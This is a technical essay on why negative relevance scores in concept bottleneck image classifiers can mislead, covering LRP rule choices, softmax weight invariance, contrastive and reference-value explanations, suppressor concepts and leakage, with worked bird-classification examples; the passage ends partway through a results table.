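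A shortcut in implementing the alpha-beta rule may have caused the negative relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, a programmer can set negative weights to zero and get the correct result whenever the inputs are non-negative. This would have worked in the encoder's convolutional layers that follow a ReLU. If the program then used the same code for the label layer, the sigmoid models would get all-positive maps and the raw-score models would get mostly reversed ones. This is speculation about the code, but a single mistake would explain both kinds of map.

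The tables could also be correct under LRP-0 if the trained label layer has no negative weights, for instance because something in training pushed them to zero. With raw scores, the class scores could then be negative, and starting from 1 would reverse the strips. The yellow belly would still have raised the oriole's score, so the absence explanation would still be wrong about it. But the sigmoid maps would be complete, since they would have no negative contributions to omit.

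The evidence is also limited to four photographs and the best of three training runs for each model. The thesis reports the same pattern in more models, but a shared program could have produced the same error in them.

### What would decide between the explanations

Reading the trained weights would settle most of the question. For the sequential model, these are the 112 weights from the concepts to the Baltimore oriole. If the negative-sum explanation is right, the weights for yellow belly and striped wing should be positive, and most or all of the 57 concepts with zero relevance should have negative weights. Four of those 57 concepts were predicted as present: white on the wing, black upperparts, small size and a perching bird's shape. If the absence explanation is right, and LRP-0 was used with a positive class score, the weights for yellow belly and striped wing should be negative. Weights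 of exactly zero would support the possibility that the layer has weights of only one sign.

The study's code is public, in a repository named *explainable-concept-bottleneck-models*, and could show which rule the program applied to the label layer. The rule may be hard to identify by reading the code, because a rule's name doesn't guarantee how the code handles negative inputs. A quick test is to run the invented four-concept layer through the same code with a starting relevance of 1. LRP-0 should return +2, +0.75, +1.25 and −3. If the program returns −8, −3, 0 and +12, it is using the positive-weights rule. TU Berlin's tutorial includes an implementation for a fully connected network, which could be used as an independent check.

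*autoLRP* (Alasad, 2026) makes such a mismatch easier to find. It can print the rule that each part of a network will run, and it stops with an error if a setting doesn't match any part. These checks would catch a rule assigned to the wrong layer, but a rule that runs as designed could still be unsuitable for negative inputs.

Rerunning the original photographs would also be straightforward. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes Zennit, a library for LRP and related methods. According to its *Getting started* guide, Zennit works only on models built strictly from PyTorch's standard modules. Furby and colleagues converted their trained label part to a single linear layer before making the maps, which should make this easier.

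For that layer, one doesn't need an LRP library, because multiplying each raw concept score by its weight gives the LRP-0 relevances when starting from the class score. If the yellow belly's product is positive, the program caused the reversal, but if it is negative, the yellow belly did lower the oriole's score.

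## Can a concept with negative relevance still favour the predicted class?

Yes, even when a program computes LRP-0 correctly. Suppose that classes A and B have equal scores before the model takes the yellow belly into account, so each has a probability of 50%. The model then detects a yellow belly, with a concept value of 1. The weight from yellow belly is −1 for class A and −3 for class B. The yellow belly's relevance for A is −1, but B loses 3 points, so A ends up 2 points ahead and its probability rises to

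$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1} \approx 0.88$$

The −1 is accurate, since A's own score fell by a point. But the yellow belly still made A more likely, so it would be wrong to read the blue segment as evidence against A. Interpreting the sign requires knowing how the concept affected the other classes and which concept value counts as the starting point.

### Different weights, same predictions

Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by computing $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Now add the same amount $d_i$ to the weights from concept i to every class. Each class score changes by $d_i a_i$, and the change cancels:

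$$p'_c = \frac{e^{s_c + d_i a_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + d_i a_i}} = \frac{e^{d_i a_i}\, e^{s_c}}{e^{d_i a_i} \sum_k e^{s_k}} = p_c$$

This holds for every image, so the two layers always make the same prediction. But the concept's relevance changes from $a_i w_{ic}$ to $a_i w_{ic} + a_i d_i$. If the concept's value $a_i$ is not zero, we can choose $d_i$ to give the concept any relevance, positive or negative.

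We can show this with numbers by adding a third class, C, to the example. The other concepts contribute 10 points to A, 10 to B and none to C, and the weight from yellow belly to C is 4.

| Added to each weight | Weights to A, B, C | Class scores | Probabilities | Relevance for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −3, 4 | 9, 7, 4 | 87.6%, 11.8%, 0.6% | −1 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 7 | 12, 10, 7 | 87.6%, 11.8%, 0.6% | +2 |
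| −4 | −5, −7, 0 | 5, 3, 0 | 87.6%, 11.8%, 0.6% | −5 |

The middle row has no negative weights, and any linear layer followed by a softmax can be rewritten this way without changing its predictions. Subtracting each concept's lowest weight to any class from all of that concept's weights leaves none negative. Subtracting the highest instead leaves none positive. If the label layer receives sigmoid outputs, LRP-0 starting from the class score would never produce a blue segment for the first version of the layer or a red one for the second.

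Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made this point more generally in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. One can add any function of the input to all of a network's class scores without changing the probabilities or the training loss, but the gradients of the individual scores will change. They conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered network that gives the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps made from its pre-softmax scores no longer highlight the soccer ball in a photograph, while those made from the probabilities stay the same. The paper concentrates on gradient methods but adds that many of its considerations extend to LRP.

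Zhang and colleagues build class heatmaps by adding up weighted concept heatmaps, and these class heatmaps have the same problem. Adding a constant to one concept's weights would add a multiple of that concept's heatmap to the heatmap of every class.

### What the signs mean in a trained layer

"Meaningless" is a little too strong for a layer that came out of ordinary training, because training tends to pick one version out of the many equivalent ones. With the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for the weight from concept i to class c is

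$$(p_c - y_c)\, a_i$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the $y_c$, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a concept's weights. The weights usually start as small random numbers whose average is near zero, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls the average closer to zero still.

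So in a layer trained this way, a negative weight means roughly that the concept supports this class less than it supports the average class. That is true of the model, but with 200 bird species it's often the wrong comparison, because the average includes gulls and woodpeckers that were never plausible predictions for a photograph of an oriole. In the example, C has almost no chance of being predicted, but its weight of 4 brings the average to zero and makes A's weight of −1 look like evidence against A.

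Other training methods produce other versions. Some concept bottleneck models penalise the absolute sizes of the weights to make most of them zero, and this penalty favours a median of zero instead of a mean of zero.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

The most direct remedy is to name a rival class and explain the gap between the two scores. On a linear label layer, the contribution of concept i to the gap between A and B is

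$$D_i = a_i\,(w_{iA} - w_{iB})$$

Any amount added to both weights cancels, so the yellow belly now gets +2 in all three rows of the table. The gap between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a contribution of +2 multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, applied this idea to concepts. An algorithm extracts ten concepts per class from the last hidden layer of an image classifier, and a person inspects example image crops to see what each one stands for. They then use integrated gradients to divide the gap between two class scores among the concepts. For the class "beagle", one concept contributes strongly negatively when the rival is the English foxhound, although an ordinary importance ranking would make it look like evidence for a beagle. Another concept is important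 for beagles in general but matters much less for telling them from foxhounds.

Visser and colleagues also removed concepts and remeasured the gap for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking moved the gap in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts. The contrastive ranking's advantage over the ordinary ranking was clearest for concepts with negative contributions. Visser and colleagues are cautious about the sizes of the contributions because their concepts only approximately reproduce the network's activations.

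They then split each contribution into the concept's effect on the target's score and its effect on the rival's, to separate shared evidence from evidence for only one class. This brings back the original problem. With weights of −1 and −3, the yellow belly's +2 consists of −1 from A's score and +3 from lowering B's score, so it appears to suppress both classes. After adding 3 to each weight, the +2 comes entirely from A, and B isn't affected. Both sets of weights give the same predictions. Their finding that beagles and foxhounds share a lot of evidence may well be right, but it depends on which version of the layer training produced.

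Evidence from text classifiers suggests that contrast sometimes makes little difference. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) started LRP from the difference between two class scores and compared the result with ordinary LRP. In two datasets with only positive and negative sentiment, the two explanations were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that LRP already takes the only alternative into account when there are two classes. The gradients above give a more specific reason. If a word feature's two weights add up to about zero, the difference between them is about twice the first weight, so the signs and rankings stay the same.

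That argument doesn't apply to 200 species. Eberle and colleagues also studied biographies of people in five medical occupations. Annotators marked the words that explained, for example, why someone was a nurse, or why they were a nurse rather than a physician. They marked about eight words for the first question and four for the second. Ordinary and contrastive model explanations matched the human annotations about equally well, with agreement scores differing by at most 0.06. But the comparison used only the highest-scoring words in each text, so it gives little information about negative scores.

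Explaining a difference between classes requires someone to choose the rival class, and that choice can determine the sign of a concept's contribution. Against C, the yellow belly contributes $-1 - 4 = -5$ to A. Both numbers are correct. If the model has confused an oriole with one particular species, that species is the obvious rival, but a confident and correct prediction may have no obvious rival.

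### Comparing a class with all its rivals

One can avoid choosing a single rival by subtracting a weighted average of the concept's weights to all the other classes:

$$C_i = a_i\Big(w_{it} - \sum_{k \neq t} \alpha_k\, w_{ik}\Big), \qquad \sum_{k \neq t} \alpha_k = 1$$

Here t is the explained class and $\alpha_k$ is the share given to rival k. Because the shares add up to 1, adding the same amount to all of a concept's weights still cancels out. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compares several ways of setting the shares. These methods give the following results for the yellow belly and class A.

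| How the rivals are weighted | Share of B | Share of C | Yellow belly's contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest rival | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| By probability | 0.95 | 0.05 | +1.67 |

Equal shares come from the earliest contrastive form of LRP. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had noticed that LRP highlighted both animals in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, whichever of the two classes it was explaining. They therefore made a second map for an opposite concept, "non-zebra", and subtracted it:

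$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

For the second map, Gu and colleagues spread the zebra's starting relevance evenly over all the other classes. The difference between the two maps highlighted only the zebra. To test the maps on 50,000 images, they covered the most relevant spot with a small patch and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. In the network AlexNet, the average drop was 0.209 with the contrastive maps and 0.162 with ordinary LRP. In VGG16, the gain was small (0.384 against 0.371), and an older method called guided backpropagation did better than both, at 0.448. The maps for similar classes still looked similar, which Gu and colleagues name as a limitation, and it is a serious one for bird species.

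On a linear label layer, equal shares are almost useless. If a concept's weights add up to zero over c classes, the average of the other weights is $-w_{it}/(c-1)$, and the contrastive score is simply

$$C_i = \frac{c}{c-1}\, a_i w_{it}$$

With 200 species, every score grows by half a percent and no sign changes. This is consistent with Wang and Wang's finding that heatmaps with equal shares were almost the same as ordinary ones on bird photographs. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same when they repeated the work. The subtraction probably helped Gu and colleagues because they used the positive-weights rule, which drops the negative weights and leaves a large common part for the subtraction to remove.

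Gu and colleagues also tried another opposite concept, made by reversing the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer. On a label layer this involves no other class, so it can't correct for rival classes. With LRP-0 it has no effect, because reversing all the weights, including the bias, flips the sign of both the numerator and the denominator. The second map then equals the first, and every difference between them is zero.

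Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that equal penalties treat a class that is clearly in the picture like one that isn't. They set the starting relevance to the slope of the explained class's probability with respect to each class score:

$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_k = -p_t\, p_k \quad (k \neq t)$$

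Likely rival classes now get a large penalty and unlikely ones almost none. In VGG16, masking the patch this version ranked as most relevant lowered the correct class's probability more than masking the patch chosen by ordinary LRP or the equal-penalty version, at all five patch sizes. The change helped most with the second most probable class, which is often a different object in the same picture. Masking the patch that ordinary LRP picked for that class made the class more probable. The maps were poor when the object filled the image or was only a small part of it.

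Neither method, in its original form, would help with the yellow belly, because both use the positive-weights rule and set negative results to zero. When concept values are non-negative, a concept with a negative weight to the explained class receives no relevance from that class, and subtracting the rivals' relevance can't raise its score above zero. A concept that favours a class by lowering its rivals' scores more than the class's own therefore always ends up with zero.

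Replacing the positive-weights rule with LRP-0 doesn't fix this on its own, because LRP-0 divides each class's starting relevance by that class's score. With scores of 9, 7 and 4, the formula of Iwana and colleagues gives the yellow belly a relevance of +0.027. Lowering all three biases by 8 would change the scores to 1, −1 and −4 and leave the probabilities the same, but the yellow belly's relevance would become −0.415. Multiplying each starting relevance by its class score before propagating solves the problem, because the scores then cancel and the relevance is +0.18 in both cases.

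This corrected version equals the row "by probability" in the table, multiplied by $p_t(1-p_t)$. Wang and Wang proved that, for gradient times input and several related methods, weighting the rivals by their probabilities amounts to explaining the softmax output instead of the class score. The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is always positive, so it doesn't affect signs or rankings within one image. But it shrinks all the contributions when the model is confident, to about a thousandth of their size at a probability of 99.9%, so it's better to leave it out when comparing images.

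Wang and Wang tested negative scores fairly directly on bird photographs, although they used heatmaps of an ordinary classifier and not concepts. They chose photographs for which the second-ranked species had a probability above 0.1, kept only the areas marked negative for that species, and blurred everything else. If those areas counted against the species, its share of the top two species' combined probability should fall. With ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps, the average share rose from 0.290 to 0.418. With the contrastive version, it fell to 0.137. Some of the rise probably comes from the blurring, which seems to bring the two species closer together, since the same test lowered the top species' share from 0.710 to 0.440. The fall to 0.137 is harder to explain that way. Eriksson and colleagues got similar results with their own code, starting from 0.288 and reaching 0.402 with ordinary heatmaps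 and 0.199 with contrastive ones. They couldn't reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, whose description lacked detail.

When rival classes are weighted by probability, the explanation emphasises those the model rates most likely, which may not be the ones a person wants to know about. If a birdwatcher asks why a bird isn't a meadowlark, but the model gave meadowlark a probability of 0.01%, that class will barely affect the explanation. The weights are also specific to one image. Changing a concept changes the probabilities, and therefore which rivals the next explanation would emphasise.

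A user may not know whether a program has explained the class score or the probability. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the final softmax, so tools such as Captum explain the class score even with methods designed for the probability. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), the two explanations can lead to "radically different conclusions" about what an activation does.

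### Zero as a reference value

Contrast with other classes corrects the weight, but the concept's value can still give the product of value and weight a misleading sign. This product measures what the concept added compared with a value of zero, which LRP-0 in effect always uses as its reference. As with integrated gradients, one can subtract another reference value $r_i$ first, which gives a relevance of $(a_i - r_i)\, w_{ic}$. These relevances add up to the difference between the actual class score and the score the layer would give if every concept had its reference value. DeepLIFT also requires a reference. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes DeepLIFT as scoring a neuron by how much its activation differs from its activation for a reference input.

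A sigmoid output of zero means that the concept is certainly absent, while a raw score of zero means that it has a probability of one half. The relevance of −12 for the missing blue crown in the four-concept example therefore rests on a comparison most people wouldn't think of making, between a bird without a blue crown and a bird with a predicted probability of one half of having one.

The following table recomputes the example with two other reference values. One is a raw score of −8 for every concept, meaning "absent". The other is an invented training average for each concept, assuming that most birds in the training data have striped wings and few have any of the other three features.

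| Concept | Raw score | Weight | Relevance against zero | Relevance against "absent" (−8) | Average raw score | Relevance against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 4 | 2 | +8 | +24 | −5 | +18 |
| Striped wing | 3 | 1 | +3 | +11 | 4 | −1 |
| Hooked bill | −5 | −1 | +5 | −3 | −7 | −2 |
| Blue crown | −8 | 1.5 | −12 | 0 | −7 | −1.5 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 32 | | 13.5 |

The model, the photograph and the class score of 4 are the same in all three cases, but only the yellow belly's relevance keeps the same sign. The blue crown goes from the largest relevance to zero when the reference is "absent", because the bird matches that reference exactly. The striped wing's relevance becomes negative when the reference is the average, because the model predicts that the striped wing is present with slightly less confidence than for a typical bird, even though its weight is positive.

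None of these references is neutral. A bird with every concept absent would have no colour, size or shape, and a bird with every concept uncertain is no more natural. The average is closer to real data, but it depends on which photographs are in the training set. Adding a thousand photographs of birds with plain wings would lower the average for striped wing and could turn that concept's relevance positive, even if the label layer didn't change. When the scores are raw, "absent" also needs a definition, which could be the 5th percentile that Koh and colleagues used for interventions.

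Sigmoid models also require a choice between zero and the average as the reference value, although zero is more sensible for them. Suppose that the four concepts have values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that 10% of the training birds have a blue crown. Against the average, the missing blue crown gets $(0 - 0.1)\times 1.5 = -0.15$, whereas against zero every missing concept gets nothing. The absence of a feature that 90% of birds have is more surprising, and against the average it would get nine times as much for the same weight.

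We can account for both a reference value and a rival class by multiplying $a_i - r_i$ by the concept's weight for class A minus its weight for class B. The product is positive if the concept favours A over B, compared with a bird that lacks this feature, and negative if it favours B.

### Printing absent concepts as "NOT"

Some concept bottleneck models account for absent concepts in how they display them. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) build the concept layer without human annotations. The language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, provides the training signal. They then rescale each concept's activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images. A concept's contribution is its rescaled activation times its weight, so it is measured relative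 to the concept's average activation on the training images.

When the rescaled value is negative, they print "NOT" in front of the concept's name. In their example of a red-headed woodpecker, the most important concept is "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also makes the model more confident. In the four-concept example, this label would make the scores for absent concepts unambiguous. The missing hooked bill's +5 would become "NOT hooked bill: +5", and the blue crown's −12 would become "NOT blue crown: −12", showing that the lack of a blue crown lowered the score.

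The "NOT" label can be wrong because a concept can score below average and still be present, or score above average and be absent. Using the averages in the table above, the invented bird would get "NOT striped wing", although the model predicts a striped wing, and "hooked bill" without a "NOT", although the model predicts no hooked bill. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, since it can't change a score's sign. A missing "NOT" should be a fairly common error for rare concepts. When nearly all training images lack a feature, the average raw score is far below zero, so an image can score above average without showing the feature.

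A rescaled value of zero has the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected one mistake by lowering the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which changed the model's prediction from "poke bonnet" to "strainer". The zero meant that the picture was average with regard to hats, not that it had no hat.

They also use "NOT" in diagrams of the label layer, but there it marks a negative weight. A concept that is present and has a negative weight appears with a "NOT" in the diagram and without one in the explanation of a single image. Readers comparing the two have to remember which sign "NOT" refers to in each.

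*VLG-CBM* (2024) keeps both the rescaling and the "NOT" label, and counts how often the label appears. Among the five largest contributions for each bird image, 23.10% were "NOT" concepts in the label-free model, compared with 0.56% (162 out of 28,950) in VLG-CBM. So two models that treat absent concepts by the same convention can differ by a factor of about 40 in how often absences rank among the main reasons. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) excludes such reasons because its decisions use only concepts with a value above zero.

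The systems of 2025 and 2026 have no common convention. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) still rescales each concept by its training mean and standard deviation and multiplies the result by the weight, so the average remains the reference. It then selects the concepts with the largest absolute contributions. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also rescales its concepts, but it uses the absolute value of each contribution to measure how many concepts a decision uses. That is reasonable for counting, but the measure can't distinguish a supporting concept from an opposing one, or a present concept from an absent one.

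*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead makes all concept values non-negative. Its method concentrates activation in far fewer concepts than a sigmoid does, without lowering accuracy. For images, the difference is at least a factor of four on the paper's measure of sparsity. As with a sigmoid, each contribution then has the same sign as its weight, and no concept needs to be marked "NOT". The weight's sign still depends on the other classes, so a concept that is present could have a negative contribution and still make the predicted class more likely, as the yellow belly did for class A.

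## Does negative relevance mean the concept is evidence against the class?

A concept with negative relevance need not be evidence against the class, even when the program is correct and the rival class and reference value are sensible. Relevance depends on the weights, which training adjusts so that they predict well together. A concept can get a negative weight because it helps correct another concept's value, even though birds with that feature are no less likely to belong to the class.

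### Suppressor concepts

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurements of brain activity. One contains the signal of interest z plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The other contains only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1, which recover the signal exactly. The weight on $x_2$ is as large in magnitude as the weight on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because it removes noise from another input.

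Concepts can be suppressors too. Suppose a label layer must distinguish a yellow-bellied species from a white-bellied one with the same pale legs. Warm evening light makes everything in a photo look yellower, so it raises the raw scores for both "yellow belly" and "yellow leg". Let the belly's score be z + d, where z is 2 for the yellow-bellied species and −2 for the other, and d is the warmth of the light. The leg's score is just d. With a weight of 1 on the belly and −1 on the leg, the score for the yellow-bellied species is (z + d) − d = z.

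| Photograph | Yellow belly: raw score | Relevance | Yellow leg: raw score | Relevance | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-bellied bird, warm light | 5 | +5 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Yellow-bellied bird, cool light | −1 | −1 | −3 | +3 | 2 |
| White-bellied bird, warm light | 1 | +1 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| White-bellied bird, cool light | −5 | −5 | −3 | +3 | −2 |

The layer classifies all four photographs correctly. In the first, the model predicts a yellow leg, and LRP-0 gives that concept a relevance of −3. This −3 only removes the part of the belly's score that came from the light. Someone reading the strip would wrongly conclude that yellow legs count against this species.

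Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more general case. The class is z = 1 or z = −1, the informative input is z plus noise, and the suppressor is pure noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of r. The most accurate classifier possible then has the weights

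$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, r\, \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

where α is a positive scaling factor. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated. A positive correlation makes it negative, and a negative correlation makes it positive. It can also be larger than the informative input's weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the informative input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the suppressor one of 0.04, but the best classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight. The combination reaches 0.92, so a training method that avoided the suppressor would produce a worse classifier.

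Since LRP-0 multiplies value by weight on a linear layer, it gives a suppressor non-zero relevance whenever its value isn't zero. Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), counterfactual explanations and the common SHAP approximations to Shapley values also give the suppressor non-zero importance, as does shuffling an input and measuring the loss of accuracy. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found this in simulations with LRP, SHAP and several other methods. The methods that correctly gave the suppressor zero all use statistics of the training data, such as the covariance between an input and the model's output. But using the data doesn't guarantee a zero, since one version of SHAP accounts for correlations between inputs and still gives the suppressor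 non-zero importance.

### Evidence alone and evidence given the other concepts

The suppressor's negative weight is correct in one sense. If we already know that the belly's raw score is 1, a high score for yellow leg makes the yellow-bellied species less likely, because it suggests that the belly's score came from the light.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their invented data, both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading G, while the amount of carbohydrate C is unrelated to diabetes. The best prediction is approximately

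$$\log\frac{P(\text{diabetes})}{P(\text{no diabetes})} = 0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109)$$

The weight of C is −0.16. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97% if C is 30 and about 0.2% if C is 90. Once we know the reading, a large breakfast is therefore strong evidence against diabetes, because it explains the high glucose. Without the reading, it is no evidence either way, and the negative weight does not show that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

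A concept can even favour the class on its own and count against it alongside another concept. This invented table sorts some birds by two concepts:

| Yellow belly | Yellow throat | Orioles | Other birds | Share of orioles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Yes | No | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| No | No | 18 | 72 | 20% |

Of the 99 birds with a yellow throat, 61 are orioles (62%), compared with 26 of the 100 birds without one (26%). To a birdwatcher who sees only the throat, yellow is evidence for an oriole. But among birds with the same belly colour, a yellow throat halves the odds of an oriole. A logistic regression (a linear layer that predicts the log-odds of "oriole" against "other") fits these numbers exactly with weights of +2.77 for the belly and −0.69 for the throat, and a bias of −1.39. For a bird with both features, LRP-0 from the class score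 gives the yellow throat a relevance of −0.69.

The sign of the throat's weight depends on which other concepts are in the list. If the designer removed "yellow belly" and retrained the layer on the same birds, the throat's weight would become +1.52. The negative sign can't come from adding the same constant to the concept's weights for all classes, as it could in a softmax layer, because this layer predicts the difference between the two classes directly.

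Martin and Haufe found the same kind of reversal in a second invented dataset, where a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes. When they computed Shapley values for BMI alongside two blood sugar measurements, a high BMI appeared to lower the risk. BMI also affects blood sugar, so a high BMI could explain a given blood sugar level instead of diabetes. In a real protein dataset, one protein on its own had a slightly positive association with the target, but its Shapley values were mixed or negative.

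Their remedy, cc-Shapley, scores a feature as if someone had set the other features by hand instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading by hand would break its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero, and in the second dataset BMI becomes positive again. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which would be hard to draw for 112 bird concepts. Martin and Haufe add that a variable must have the same meaning throughout the dataset, which is typically untrue of images.

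### Weights that the annotations don't determine

In the oriole table, the ten birds with a yellow belly and no yellow throat help separate the two concepts. Class-level annotation removes such cases within a species, because it gives every photograph of a species the same list of concepts.

The class-level playing cards are an extreme example because the six and nine of diamonds occur only in the flush, and always together. Suppose these two cards must together add 4 points to the flush's score in a linear label layer. Weights of 2 and 2 would do this, and so would 5 and −1. Both pairs give identical predictions for annotated hands, but with the second pair, the nine of diamonds gets a relevance of −1 in every flush. Plain gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so any difference between them comes from their random starting values.

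The sign can be undetermined even when bird concepts don't coincide perfectly. A label layer trained on class-level annotations receives at most 200 different inputs, one per species, however many photographs there are. One layer that classifies them all correctly gives each species a weight of +1 from every concept it has, a weight of −1 from every concept it lacks, and a bias equal to minus the number of concepts it has. The class score is then minus the number of concepts on which the bird differs from the species' list, so the correct species scores 0 and all others score less.

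If we change the weight from yellow belly to Baltimore oriole from +1 to −1, the oriole's score falls from 0 to −2 for orioles, and falls or stays the same for other birds. If every other species differs from the oriole in at least three concepts, the layer still classifies every annotated bird correctly, but the yellow belly now has negative relevance. Whether this weight is positive or negative, we can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like by multiplying all the weights and biases by a large enough number. So we can't conclude from perfect accuracy or a tiny loss that the weight is positive.

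Ordinary training makes the reversed version less likely, because it tends to give a class's typical features positive weights. But the sign then depends on the training procedure as well as on the birds. In sequential and joint training, the label layer receives predicted values that vary between photographs of the same species, which constrains the weights further. Some of that variation comes from lighting and the encoder's errors, which is the kind of shared noise that creates suppressors.

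These effects change the signs of individual weights. They don't explain why all the present concepts in a published strip turned negative together.

### Leakage

So far, "yellow belly" has at least been a noisy measurement of the belly. Its value can also contain information about other things, which researchers call leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms. In concepts-task leakage, a concept's predicted value $\hat c_i$ contains more information about the label y than the annotation $c_i$ does. In interconcept leakage, it contains more information about another concept $c_j$:

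$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y), \qquad I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

In one of their experiments, the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. The following values are invented, but they show how a model can leak in this task without making a single concept error:

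| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Predicted value of concept 1 | Relevance with a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 | +2 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.9 | +4.5 |
| Present | Present | Yes | 0.9 | +4.5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, concept 1 is predicted correctly in every row, but its value is higher in the second row than in the first only because concept 2 is present. If the four cases are equally common, the annotation of concept 1 provides 0.31 bits about the label, while the predicted value provides 0.81 bits, enough to determine the label completely. The extra 1.5 points of relevance are assigned to concept 1 but are due to concept 2. With raw scores, the values 0.1 and 0.4 become about −2.2 and −0.4, so leakage would instead change how negative an absent concept's relevance is.

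Parisini and colleagues compared three models on this task. The first converts its concept predictions to 0 or 1 before they reach the label layer, so they cannot carry extra information. The other two pass on probabilities. When the penalty for concept errors was small, the values of concept 1 were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Leakage also increases when the list of concepts is incomplete or the label layer is unsuitable for the task. Parisini and colleagues propose scores for the two forms of leakage, and these scores are better than earlier measures at predicting how models respond to corrected concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on information theory, tested mainly on synthetic data.

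Furby and colleagues applied one of the earlier measures to the playing cards. This measure is 0 if the predicted concepts contain exactly as much information about each other as the annotations do, and 1 if every predicted concept reveals all the others. It averaged 0.21 for random cards, 0.19 for balanced hands and 0.26 for class-level hands. In the class-level version, the value for the four of clubs accurately predicted the six and nine of diamonds, although neither card ever appears in a hand with the four of clubs.

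Research on the problem goes back to two papers from 2021. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the concept's pixels. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that label layers can use extra information in probabilities and raw scores.

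Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage. A model can't recognise reptiles well from a list of concepts that omits scales unless it gets information about scales some other way, and real lists are nearly always incomplete. When he shortened the list for the bird dataset, independently trained models lost more accuracy than the other models. He argues that a leaking model can still be accurate and respond well to corrections, and that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

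That is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a classifier, but it doesn't help someone interpret a signed score. If the concept list omits scales and nothing leaks, the model may be inaccurate, but a score for "four legs" still refers to a prediction about legs. If information about scales leaks into that prediction, a negative score could reflect either legs or scales.

### Which pixels drive a concept

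Tracing a concept value back to the image is one way to check what it refers to. Furby and colleagues did this for the birds in 2023 and measured the distance from the most relevant pixel to the marked position of the body part. The average distance was around 100 pixels with LRP and about a third greater with integrated gradients, in images only 299 pixels wide. The relevance maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike for the same bird, so the encoder had probably learned to predict both from the same features.

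The playing cards gave much better results in 2024. For each card, Furby and colleagues calculated the share of the positive relevance on the three visible cards that fell on the correct one. The expected share would be about a third if the model couldn't tell the cards apart.

| Model and dataset | Positive relevance on the correct card | Negative relevance on the correct card |
|---|---|---|
| Concept model, random cards or balanced hands | mostly 70–80% | mostly 10–30% |
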